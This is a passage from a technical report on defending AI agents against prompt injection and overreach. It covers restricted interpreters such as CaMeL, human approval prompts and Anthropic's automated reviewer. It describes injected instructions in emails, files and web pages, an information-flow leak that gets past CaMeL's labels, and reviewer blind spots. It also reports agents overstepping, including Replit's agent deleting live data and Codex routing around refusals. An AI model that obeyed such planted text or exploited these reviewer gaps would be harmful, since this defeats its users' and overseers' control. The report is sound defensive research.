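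The three npm entries have the same weakness as `make clean` because what they do depends on scripts in the project's `package.json` file. If someone adds a deployment step to the build script, `npm run build` will release the site without anyone's approval, so the developers should review changes to those scripts as carefully as changes to the allowlist.

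## Running generated programs through a separate interpreter

An allowlist controls which commands the shell may run, but what those commands do depends on the project. With an external interpreter, the model has no shell and instead writes a program in a restricted language. The interpreter, which is a separate program, parses what the model wrote, rejects anything outside a fixed list of operations, checks the arguments and carries out the operations itself. The interpreter's developers write the code for each operation, so its effect is the same in every project.

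### A sales report in four operations

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to "send Priya the third-quarter sales by region". The company has given the assistant a language with four operations:

- `read_sales(quarter)` fetches the sales records for one quarter.
- `total_by(records, column)` adds up the records by region, product or month.
- `make_report(table, title)` turns a table of totals into a document.
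- `send_report(report, recipient)` emails the document to a member of the sales team.

The model writes this program:

```
records = read_sales("2026-Q3")
totals = total_by(records, "region")
report = make_report(totals, "Sales by region")
send_report(report, "priya@example.com")
```

The interpreter parses the text into a syntax tree, a structured form that shows each call and its arguments. It confirms that all four operations are on its list, that the quarter is in the right format, that `region` is a permitted column and that Priya's address belongs to the sales team. Then it runs the program.

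Now suppose the manager pasted a customer's email into the request, and hidden text in the email persuaded the model to change the last line:

```
records = read_sales("2026-Q3")
totals = total_by(records, "region")
report = make_report(totals, "Sales by region")
send_report(report, "archive@example.net")
```

This program uses only permitted operations, but the recipient check stops it because `archive@example.net` is not on the sales team's list. A program containing `run_shell(...)` would have failed earlier, since the language has no such operation.

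The interpreter should check as much as it can before running the first line, because a refusal on line four could leave the task half done. But some values don't exist until the program runs. If the manager had asked to send the report to whoever had emailed to request it, the interpreter could check the address only after reading the inbox.

In this design, no model reads the sales records. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend the same arrangement for an agent that answers questions from a company database, because instructions planted in the database then can't influence a model. The drawback is that the agent can't check whether the results answer the question. The checks also don't catch unintentional mistakes, so a program that reported the wrong quarter would pass.

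### From fixed actions to ordinary Python

The strictest design is what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern. The model picks from ready-made actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results. Planted text in the results therefore cannot affect it, but the agent can handle only requests its developers foresaw.

A small language restricts the model less because the model can combine operations. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes one built for an agent that compiles bibliographies. Its three operations search DBLP, a database of computer science papers, fetch an entry, and append an entry to a file. The model writes in Haskell, where a program's type shows which outside effects it can have. The program may do any calculation, but its type must limit its outside effects to those three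 operations. If the model calls Haskell's ordinary function for writing files, the type checker rejects the program before it runs and returns the error so the model can try again. The append operation accepts only entries that came from the fetch operation, so the model cannot add an invented one. In a test of 100 tasks, none of this agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

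Developers can also let the model write ordinary Python, then check the code's syntax tree for forbidden features. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) recommends this for a support assistant tested at Adobe. The check would permit listed modules such as `math` and `json`, and block those that start other programs or open network connections. A syntax-tree check recognises an import however the model formats it, and ignores the same text in a comment. But Costa's prototype only searched the code for strings such as `sudo` and `curl`, so its results are not evidence that the syntax-tree check works.

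Python is also hard to confine. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises its dynamic typing, its use of exceptions for control flow, and its reflection, which lets a running program look up its own parts. With reflection, a program can reach a forbidden function through a name it builds at runtime, which never appears in the syntax tree. A check on imports therefore needs further restrictions on the language, a sandbox, or both.

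### The commit boundary pattern

The loosest design in this range lets general-purpose code run, but puts checks before and after it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, calls this the commit boundary pattern:

1. A parser builds the syntax tree and refuses code with syntax errors.
2. An analysis of the tree estimates the risk from system calls, network use and file access.
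3. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a person must approve the code. When human approval is switched off, the system refuses it.
4. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access.
5. The system checks the output and returns it only if it passes.

Maloyan puts the added delay at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container starts from scratch. Starting the container takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of that, but only about 0.05 seconds if containers are ready in advance. The breakdown gives no times for parsing and analysis, only how the work grows with the length of the code, so the total is better read as an estimate than a measurement. It excludes the time the code takes to run and any wait for a person.

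There is no separate figure for how much protection the pattern provides. In a test of 847 attack scenarios, the pattern and five other defences together cut the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. If the container has network access, the code can send data out before the final check.

### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

The recipient check in the sales example works because the company knows every acceptable address in advance. Often the company doesn't know them all, and the safety of an action depends on where a value came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an interpreter designed to track where values come from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, class it as a "code-then-execute" design, one of six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material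 must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
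3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, extracts Bob's address from the messages. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with a label showing that it came from the channel. The privileged model never sees it.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool call and the labels on its arguments. If the policy requires a recipient from a trusted source, it refuses.

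Someone who posts in the channel can plant a false address but cannot add a step to the program. The program is a much firmer commitment than an ordinary coding agent's prose plan, which the agent often fails to follow.

### CaMeL's results with and without its policies

Two groups reran CaMeL on parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to text planted to divert them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, and Zhou and colleagues ran the 21 tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. These figures are for runs without attacks.

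| Rerun | Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack | Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack | Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack | GPT 5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
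| Zhou and colleagues, Slack | Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The policies blocked between two-fifths and about two-thirds of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. The runs without policies still kept the privileged and quarantined models apart, so the table doesn't show CaMeL's full effect on task completion compared with an ordinary agent.

Results on the whole benchmark vary widely. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' rerun, but 29 of 97 in *SecureClaw* (2026), where none of 629 attacks succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results, which range from 1.4% of travel tasks with one model to 81.4% of office tasks with another. CaMeL's success rate depends so much on the model and the kind of task that no single figure describes it well.

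Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the payee's account number comes from the file. A policy that allows only account numbers given in the user's words blocks the payment, whether the bill is genuine or forged. In this report's terms, the policies have a high false-block rate.

The benefit of the policies is harder to measure. In the Slack tests, every model resisted all 105 attacks without them. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so separating the models was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47 pairings, CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 resisted 138 of 141 attempts without policies and all 141 with them.

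The separation can also fail when a task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In one such task, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and used the file's contents to select which branch to run. The program was in effect an interpreter for the attacker's instructions, and two attacks succeeded this way when no policies were in place.

These attacks were fairly weak. Zhou and colleagues simulated a stronger attacker in their own system by forcing the models that read outside data to obey any planted instruction. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies are therefore most useful where attackers are determined and a successful attack would do serious harm.

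Garby and colleagues recovered many of the lost tasks by letting the model that writes the program declare, before any outside data arrives, which untrusted values it will accept. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

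### Errors in the interpreter

The protection an interpreter gives depends on how well its own code works. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into longer text. Ordinary programs do this routinely, for instance to compose a message.

They also describe a subtler leak, in which a program reveals whether a secret bank balance is above a threshold:

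```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(...)
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the line that changes `rich`. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program assigns to it, so `rich` still counts as public. The program then sends the email, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would struggle to exploit this directly, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text. But this flaw means CaMeL's labels cannot support a general guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, has the same problem.

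Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter, LLMbda, and a computer-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. The proof's guarantee still depends on developers labeling each data source properly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

### Permitted operations in harmful combinations

Checking each operation separately can miss harm that comes from combining them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent limited to `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. Planted text could still cause it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. In the sales language, a program could email Priya the same report five hundred times without failing a check.

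CaMeLoT, a successor to CaMeL that Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, addresses some of these cases by checking the whole program before it runs. It maps the states the program can reach. A model checker, a tool that searches every route through this map, then checks the program against rules about the order of actions, such as "request approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If a route breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that route to the language model and prompts it for a corrected program.

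In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs the researchers had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. A large gap is unsurprising, because the researchers chose most of the rules for being ones CaMeL cannot express. CaMeLoT also can't replace checks at run time. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools that change something, and most of the rest depend on facts that exist only while the program is running. The approval rule requires only that the program request approval, so a separate check has to confirm that somebody gave it.

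Policies are harder still to write for operations with no fixed meaning. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, so a policy on clicks does little to separate safe actions from harmful ones. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The program already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't need to add one.

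### Upkeep and lost flexibility

Someone has to write each operation, its argument checks and its policies, and revise them when the tools change. Odersky and colleagues give a rare estimate of this work for TACIT, their system for checking programs written in a restricted form of Scala. The shared part is about 1,000 lines of code, and the operations for airline or retail customer service take a few hundred more. Models had to retry 0.3% to 7.9% of the programs they wrote for these services, usually because of compilation errors.

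A restricted language doesn't always reduce what an agent can do. On the customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. TACIT's operations matched the existing tools one for one, so the models could still do everything the tasks required.

Performance drops more on tasks that are hard to plan in advance. Because Foerster and colleagues' planner cannot see the screen, its program has to handle whatever might appear there. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working normally.

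On a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. The loss is small, but a coding agent also has to run the project's tests and build scripts, and Odersky and colleagues warn that programs started this way escape the language's checks. That leaves a list of permitted commands, which has the weaknesses of any shell allowlist, so they recommend adding a sandbox. External interpreters are therefore a better fit for agents that send reports, query records or handle bookings than for general coding agents.

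### Use in production

There is little public evidence of production use. The tests of CaMeL and its successors used benchmarks and simulations. Costa used the Adobe assistant on real support tickets, but as a proof of concept with one operator and without the recommended syntax-tree check. Maloyan reports a production deployment at Viasat, a satellite communications company, but it used a different tool from the same thesis rather than the commit boundary pattern. A Mars rover has driven on commands that a model wrote in the specialised Rover Markup Language, although engineers also simulated and reviewed them. Companies may run such interpreters without publishing the details, so these cases don't show that production use is rare.

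## Asking a person before a command runs

An external interpreter can reject operations outside its permitted list, but it cannot determine whether the user wants a permitted one. Coding agents also run ordinary shell commands, whose effects no interpreter controls. In both cases, a harness can show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action before it happens. The protection depends on what the prompt shows and how carefully the user reads it.

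### A poor request and a better one

Suppose an agent is tidying up an online shop's software and wants to remove the column of fax numbers from the customer table in the live database. It could ask in either of these ways:

| | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `npm run db:push` | `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN fax` |
| Target | Not shown | The live database, `shop-production` |
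| Predicted effect | "Updates the database" | Deletes 1,912 fax numbers and changes no other column |
| Way back | Not shown | Only by restoring the 02:00 backup |
| Reason | Not shown | The user asked to "remove fields we no longer use" |
| State it applies to | Not shown | Database version 87, with 1,912 fax numbers |
| Valid until | No limit | 14:35, 15 minutes after approval |
| If nobody answers | Not shown | The column stays |

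Someone who sees only `npm run db:push` may assume that it updates a test copy. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, shows this command in its account of how Replit's agent erased Jason Lemkin's live data. Nobody had seen the exact database change before it ran.

The lecture is about systems that developers build themselves, where no harness prompt appears unless someone writes one. Its main rule is that an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state, never a goal. "Remove fields we no longer use" is a goal, and an agent could pursue it by deleting a column that the accounts department still needs. For the fax column, the process would work like this:

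1. The agent writes the exact change without running it, and a program records the state of the database.
2. The program checks that the table and column exist and that the agent may request such a change at all. A forbidden request never reaches a person.
3. The program computes a digest of the request, a short code that changes if any detail changes. When someone approves, the program stores the digest with that person's verified identity, the time, an expiry 15 minutes later and a code that works only once.
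4. Just before running the change, the program computes the digest again and rechecks the database. If a colleague has added another fax number in the meantime, it stops and prepares a new request.
5. Afterwards, the program writes a receipt recording who approved the change and what happened to the database. It checks the database itself, because the agent's own report is not evidence.

UT Austin says an unavailable approver never counts as permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives similar guidance in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request can go to a second reviewer or a manager, and the usual fallback is to block the action. AWS also recommends logging who reviewed the request, when the system notified them and when they responded. Many approvals given within a second would strongly suggest that reviewers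 aren't reading the requests.

AWS says a common mistake is to show reviewers only the action, without its consequences or the agent's reasons. It also warns against making them search through raw logs, and suggests putting the main facts in the approval request and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

A program should produce those facts by inspecting the change, because an agent's summary may be wrong or shaped by an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them down with requests.

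Refusals need as much care as approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In the shop example, the choice would be between "don't run this command" and "don't delete anything from the live database".

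All this preparation makes sense for a database change, where a program can count the affected rows beforehand. A harness can't do the same for an arbitrary shell command.

### What a high approval rate can tell

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The company takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

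The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a person is reviewing commands carefully, because a careful person can approve more requests than an inattentive one. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a person who refuses only those 10 approves 99%. An inattentive person who refuses 30 at random approves 97% and, on average, stops fewer than one of the dangerous requests.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of commands that reach a prompt may have changed.

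### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence of whether people notice danger. The company hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

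The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated reviewer 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

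Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the model reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Six is a small number, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but the commands the reviewer missed don't seem to have been obvious to people.

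This is a strong argument against adding a routine prompt on top of a reviewer. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one more dangerous command than the reviewer stops alone. The study didn't test rare, detailed requests like the one for the fax column, so the argument doesn't extend to them.

### Why more prompts can mean less safety

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Still, the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

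*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more actions can make a gate less safe, because reviewers tire. Its evidence comes from modelling rather than from observing people, but Anthropic's two rates allow a rough check.

Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions in a session, with 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If a person must approve all 500, one dangerous action falls among the first 50, where the catch rate is 17%, and nine come later, where it is 5%. The person catches about 0.6 dangerous actions on average (1 × 17% + 9 × 5%). If a rule instead picks out the 40 riskiest actions for approval, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, and the rest run without asking, the person catches about 1.4 on average (8 × 17%). That is more than twice as many, with less than a tenth of the prompts.

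The result depends on how many of the dangerous actions the rule picks out. If it had picked out only 3, the expected number caught would have been about 0.5, slightly worse than asking about everything. Catching 1.4 out of 10 is still poor, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't remove the need for a sandbox or a reviewer.

### How far to trust the tester study

Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default, which is a reason to look closely at the study's design. However, the company also published the overlap figures, which outsiders can use to check its reasoning.

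The testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer with two years of work in a folder may react to a deletion that a hired tester would approve. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than a developer in a hurry, and we can't tell from the study which effect is larger. It is also unclear how experienced the testers were. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but the chart that the programmer Simon Willison discussed on his blog describes them as developers.

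The most serious gap is that the study doesn't compare how often the reviewer and the testers blocked harmless commands. Anthropic measured this for its reviewer on other data but has published no such figure for the testers, so the study doesn't show which of them is better overall at separating dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work, and a model graded the harm.

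Careful review can still be useful. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The tester study is evidence about what people typically do, rather than what an attentive expert could do.

### What independent studies found

One experiment produced very different results on how much people catch. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

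People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They also let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, which implies they wrongly blocked about 6%.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. There were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused, so people had little time to tire and good reason to stay suspicious. Developers see hundreds of shell commands, nearly all of them harmless. Yan's results suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed human limit and that better prompts might help, but they don't show that developers catch most dangerous commands.

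In a second group in the same experiment, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. It passed on all seven unwanted actions, but participants approved 46% of them. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions as before, so people may not have realised that the model had singled these actions out. A prompt that follows an automated warning should probably include the warning.

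A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They later approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about under those rules.

A laboratory study of programmers comes closer to coding work, although it tested how they checked finished code rather than how they answered approval prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

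Participants seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. In a small sample, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. The self-reported 47.7% is probably too high, given how confident Dissanayake's participants were when they were wrong.

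Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who review code carefully evidently don't always take the same care with commands, perhaps because a code change gives them something concrete to inspect.

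Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect much from training on the risks, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness.

### People who leave the prompts behind

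Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The 62% is easy to misread because it combines people who turn off every check with anyone who has clicked "don't ask again" even once, even for a harmless test command in a single project. The 25% is more worrying because those sessions have no approval prompts from the start. Some may run in a disposable container, where bypassing the prompts can be reasonable, but the figure doesn't separate these from sessions on a developer's own machine.

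One of Salerno's interviewees said that prompts defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they couldn't inspect and had little control over. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted the automated reviewer because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely.

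A strict approval setting that people turn off protects less than a looser one that they keep. A team that compares an automated reviewer with careful manual approval may be comparing it with a practice its developers gave up months ago.

A "don't ask again" option can be a sensible compromise if, like a good allowlist entry, it covers very little. AWS adds that people should be able to revoke such permissions. The riskiest operations should either be excluded or require people to renew the permission regularly.

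A harness also shouldn't create these permissions automatically from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues point out that someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or in a hurry, and hasn't necessarily decided to allow the command permanently.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

UT Austin sorts actions by how serious their effects are and whether anyone can undo them:

| Kind of effect | Examples | Control |
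|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading the project, inspecting logs | Run automatically, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Run automatically and keep a record of the changes |
| Shared but reversible | Opening a draft pull request | Run and notify people |
| External and consequential | Sending email, publishing grades, deploying software | One person approves the exact action |
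| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people approve, or someone uses a closely logged emergency procedure |

The fax column belongs in the last row. Most of a coding agent's actions belong in the first two rows, which should have no prompt, according to the lecture.

AWS is stricter about small changes. Its baseline lets read-only operations run without approval but requires one reviewer for low-risk writes. That may suit a business agent that updates a few customer records a day, but a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in a session, and reviewing each edit would again produce the excessive prompts that AWS warns against.

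In both cases, fixed rules should determine an action's final risk rating, as AWS advises, because text planted in a request could cause a model to label the action harmless.

Developers' preferences broadly match the lower rows of the table. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. But 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous, as with "clean up old branches", and ranking commands by danger would not identify those cases.

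Anthropic makes automated review the default but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For such actions, one person's approval may be added to the automated reviewer's. The overlap figures suggest that this will help only if the prompt, unlike those the testers saw, is rare and shows the action's effects.

The number of prompts needs a limit too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for reviewers, and pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed it. Otherwise, a team that doubles its agents also doubles the prompts, and each one gets less attention.

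Even when a command could do severe harm, a prompt is justified only if the person has information that the rules and the automated reviewer lack, and the prompt shows enough for them to use it. For example, if the prompt lists eleven branches on the shared server, with the author and date of the last change to each, a developer can recognise that three belong to a colleague on holiday. They couldn't make that kind of judgement from a prompt that showed only `make clean`.

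## Handing approval to a second model

A harness can send most routine approval requests to an automated reviewer, so that people answer only the few that need their knowledge. Claude Code does this in auto mode, and Codex does it with Auto-review. The two reviewers check different actions and use different evidence.

### How auto mode decides

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, many actions never reached the reviewer. The harness allowed tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, and anything covered by the user's narrow allow rules. It also allowed edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. The reviewer handled everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

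The reviewer was a separate instance of a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, and it worked in two stages:

1. A fast filter read the conversation and answered only whether to block the action. Its instructions told it to block when in doubt. If it allowed the action, the action ran.
2. If the filter flagged the action, the model read the same material again, reasoned through it and made the final decision.

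The reasoning stage reviews only the actions the filter blocks, so it can reverse false blocks but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter lets through. It also sometimes releases an action that the filter was right to block.

The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents. The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal data elsewhere or switching off logging. A few exceptions cover routine work, such as installing packages the project already lists. An organisation can add its own servers and services to those the reviewer trusts.

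After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the approval prompts normally return. In March, runs with no user present stopped at that point instead. According to Anthropic's current documentation, they now continue without the refused action.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

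The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Before each review, the harness removes the agent's text and the tool results.

The agent's text could lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete branches on a shared server might write that the user "implicitly approved this earlier", and a reviewer that reads this might accept the claim.

Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The reviewer never reads the page, so the page can't influence it. The reviewer does see the agent's command to send the passwords and can refuse it because the user never asked for that.

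Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer could read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. It also has no access to a Makefile that the agent has only read, so it has to evaluate `make clean` mostly from the command's text.

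Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts that the harness collects itself. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether any exists and tells the reviewer. Caper, a research system, goes further and shows its reviewer the observed effects of a command.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection. An attack succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite any warning and the reviewer then accepts the resulting action.

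When the main agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, its instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything the main agent requests looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user wrote. It also checks the subagent's actions at the end, in case planted text misled the subagent.

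### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False blocks on real tool calls | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
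| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. There were only 52 such cases, 9 of them missed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The figure for synthetic leaks is more precise, but agents in ordinary use may not leak data in the ways that Anthropic's generated examples do.

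The 52 cases may also be easier than average, because the set includes only overeager actions that a person or a later check had noticed. Actions that nobody notices are probably harder for a model to recognise too.

### What the rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the reviewer and 10 of them are dangerous. Anthropic's rates for real tool calls and overeager actions then give these results:

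| | Dangerous actions blocked (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 9 | About 850 | 1% |
| Both stages | About 8 | About 40 | 17% |

The reasoning stage prevents about 810 needless refusals and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is probably a good trade, because few developers would tolerate the filter alone. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session of entirely harmless actions would reach the limit of twenty refusals after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

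Even with both stages, five out of six refusals in this example are mistakes. Most of these mistakes do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the same work. But a developer who sees mostly mistaken refusals may start to override them without checking, much as people approve prompts by reflex.

The share of correct refusals depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would block 83 of them and still about 40 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its refusals would be correct.

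The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a reviewer prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if each session had 26 reviewed actions, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions even if no agent attempted anything dangerous.

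### Mistaking an earlier instruction for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then propose a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The reviewer allows the force-push because the request seems related. It can also treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

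Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would also block actions that users meant to authorise, because people rarely spell out every step they expect.

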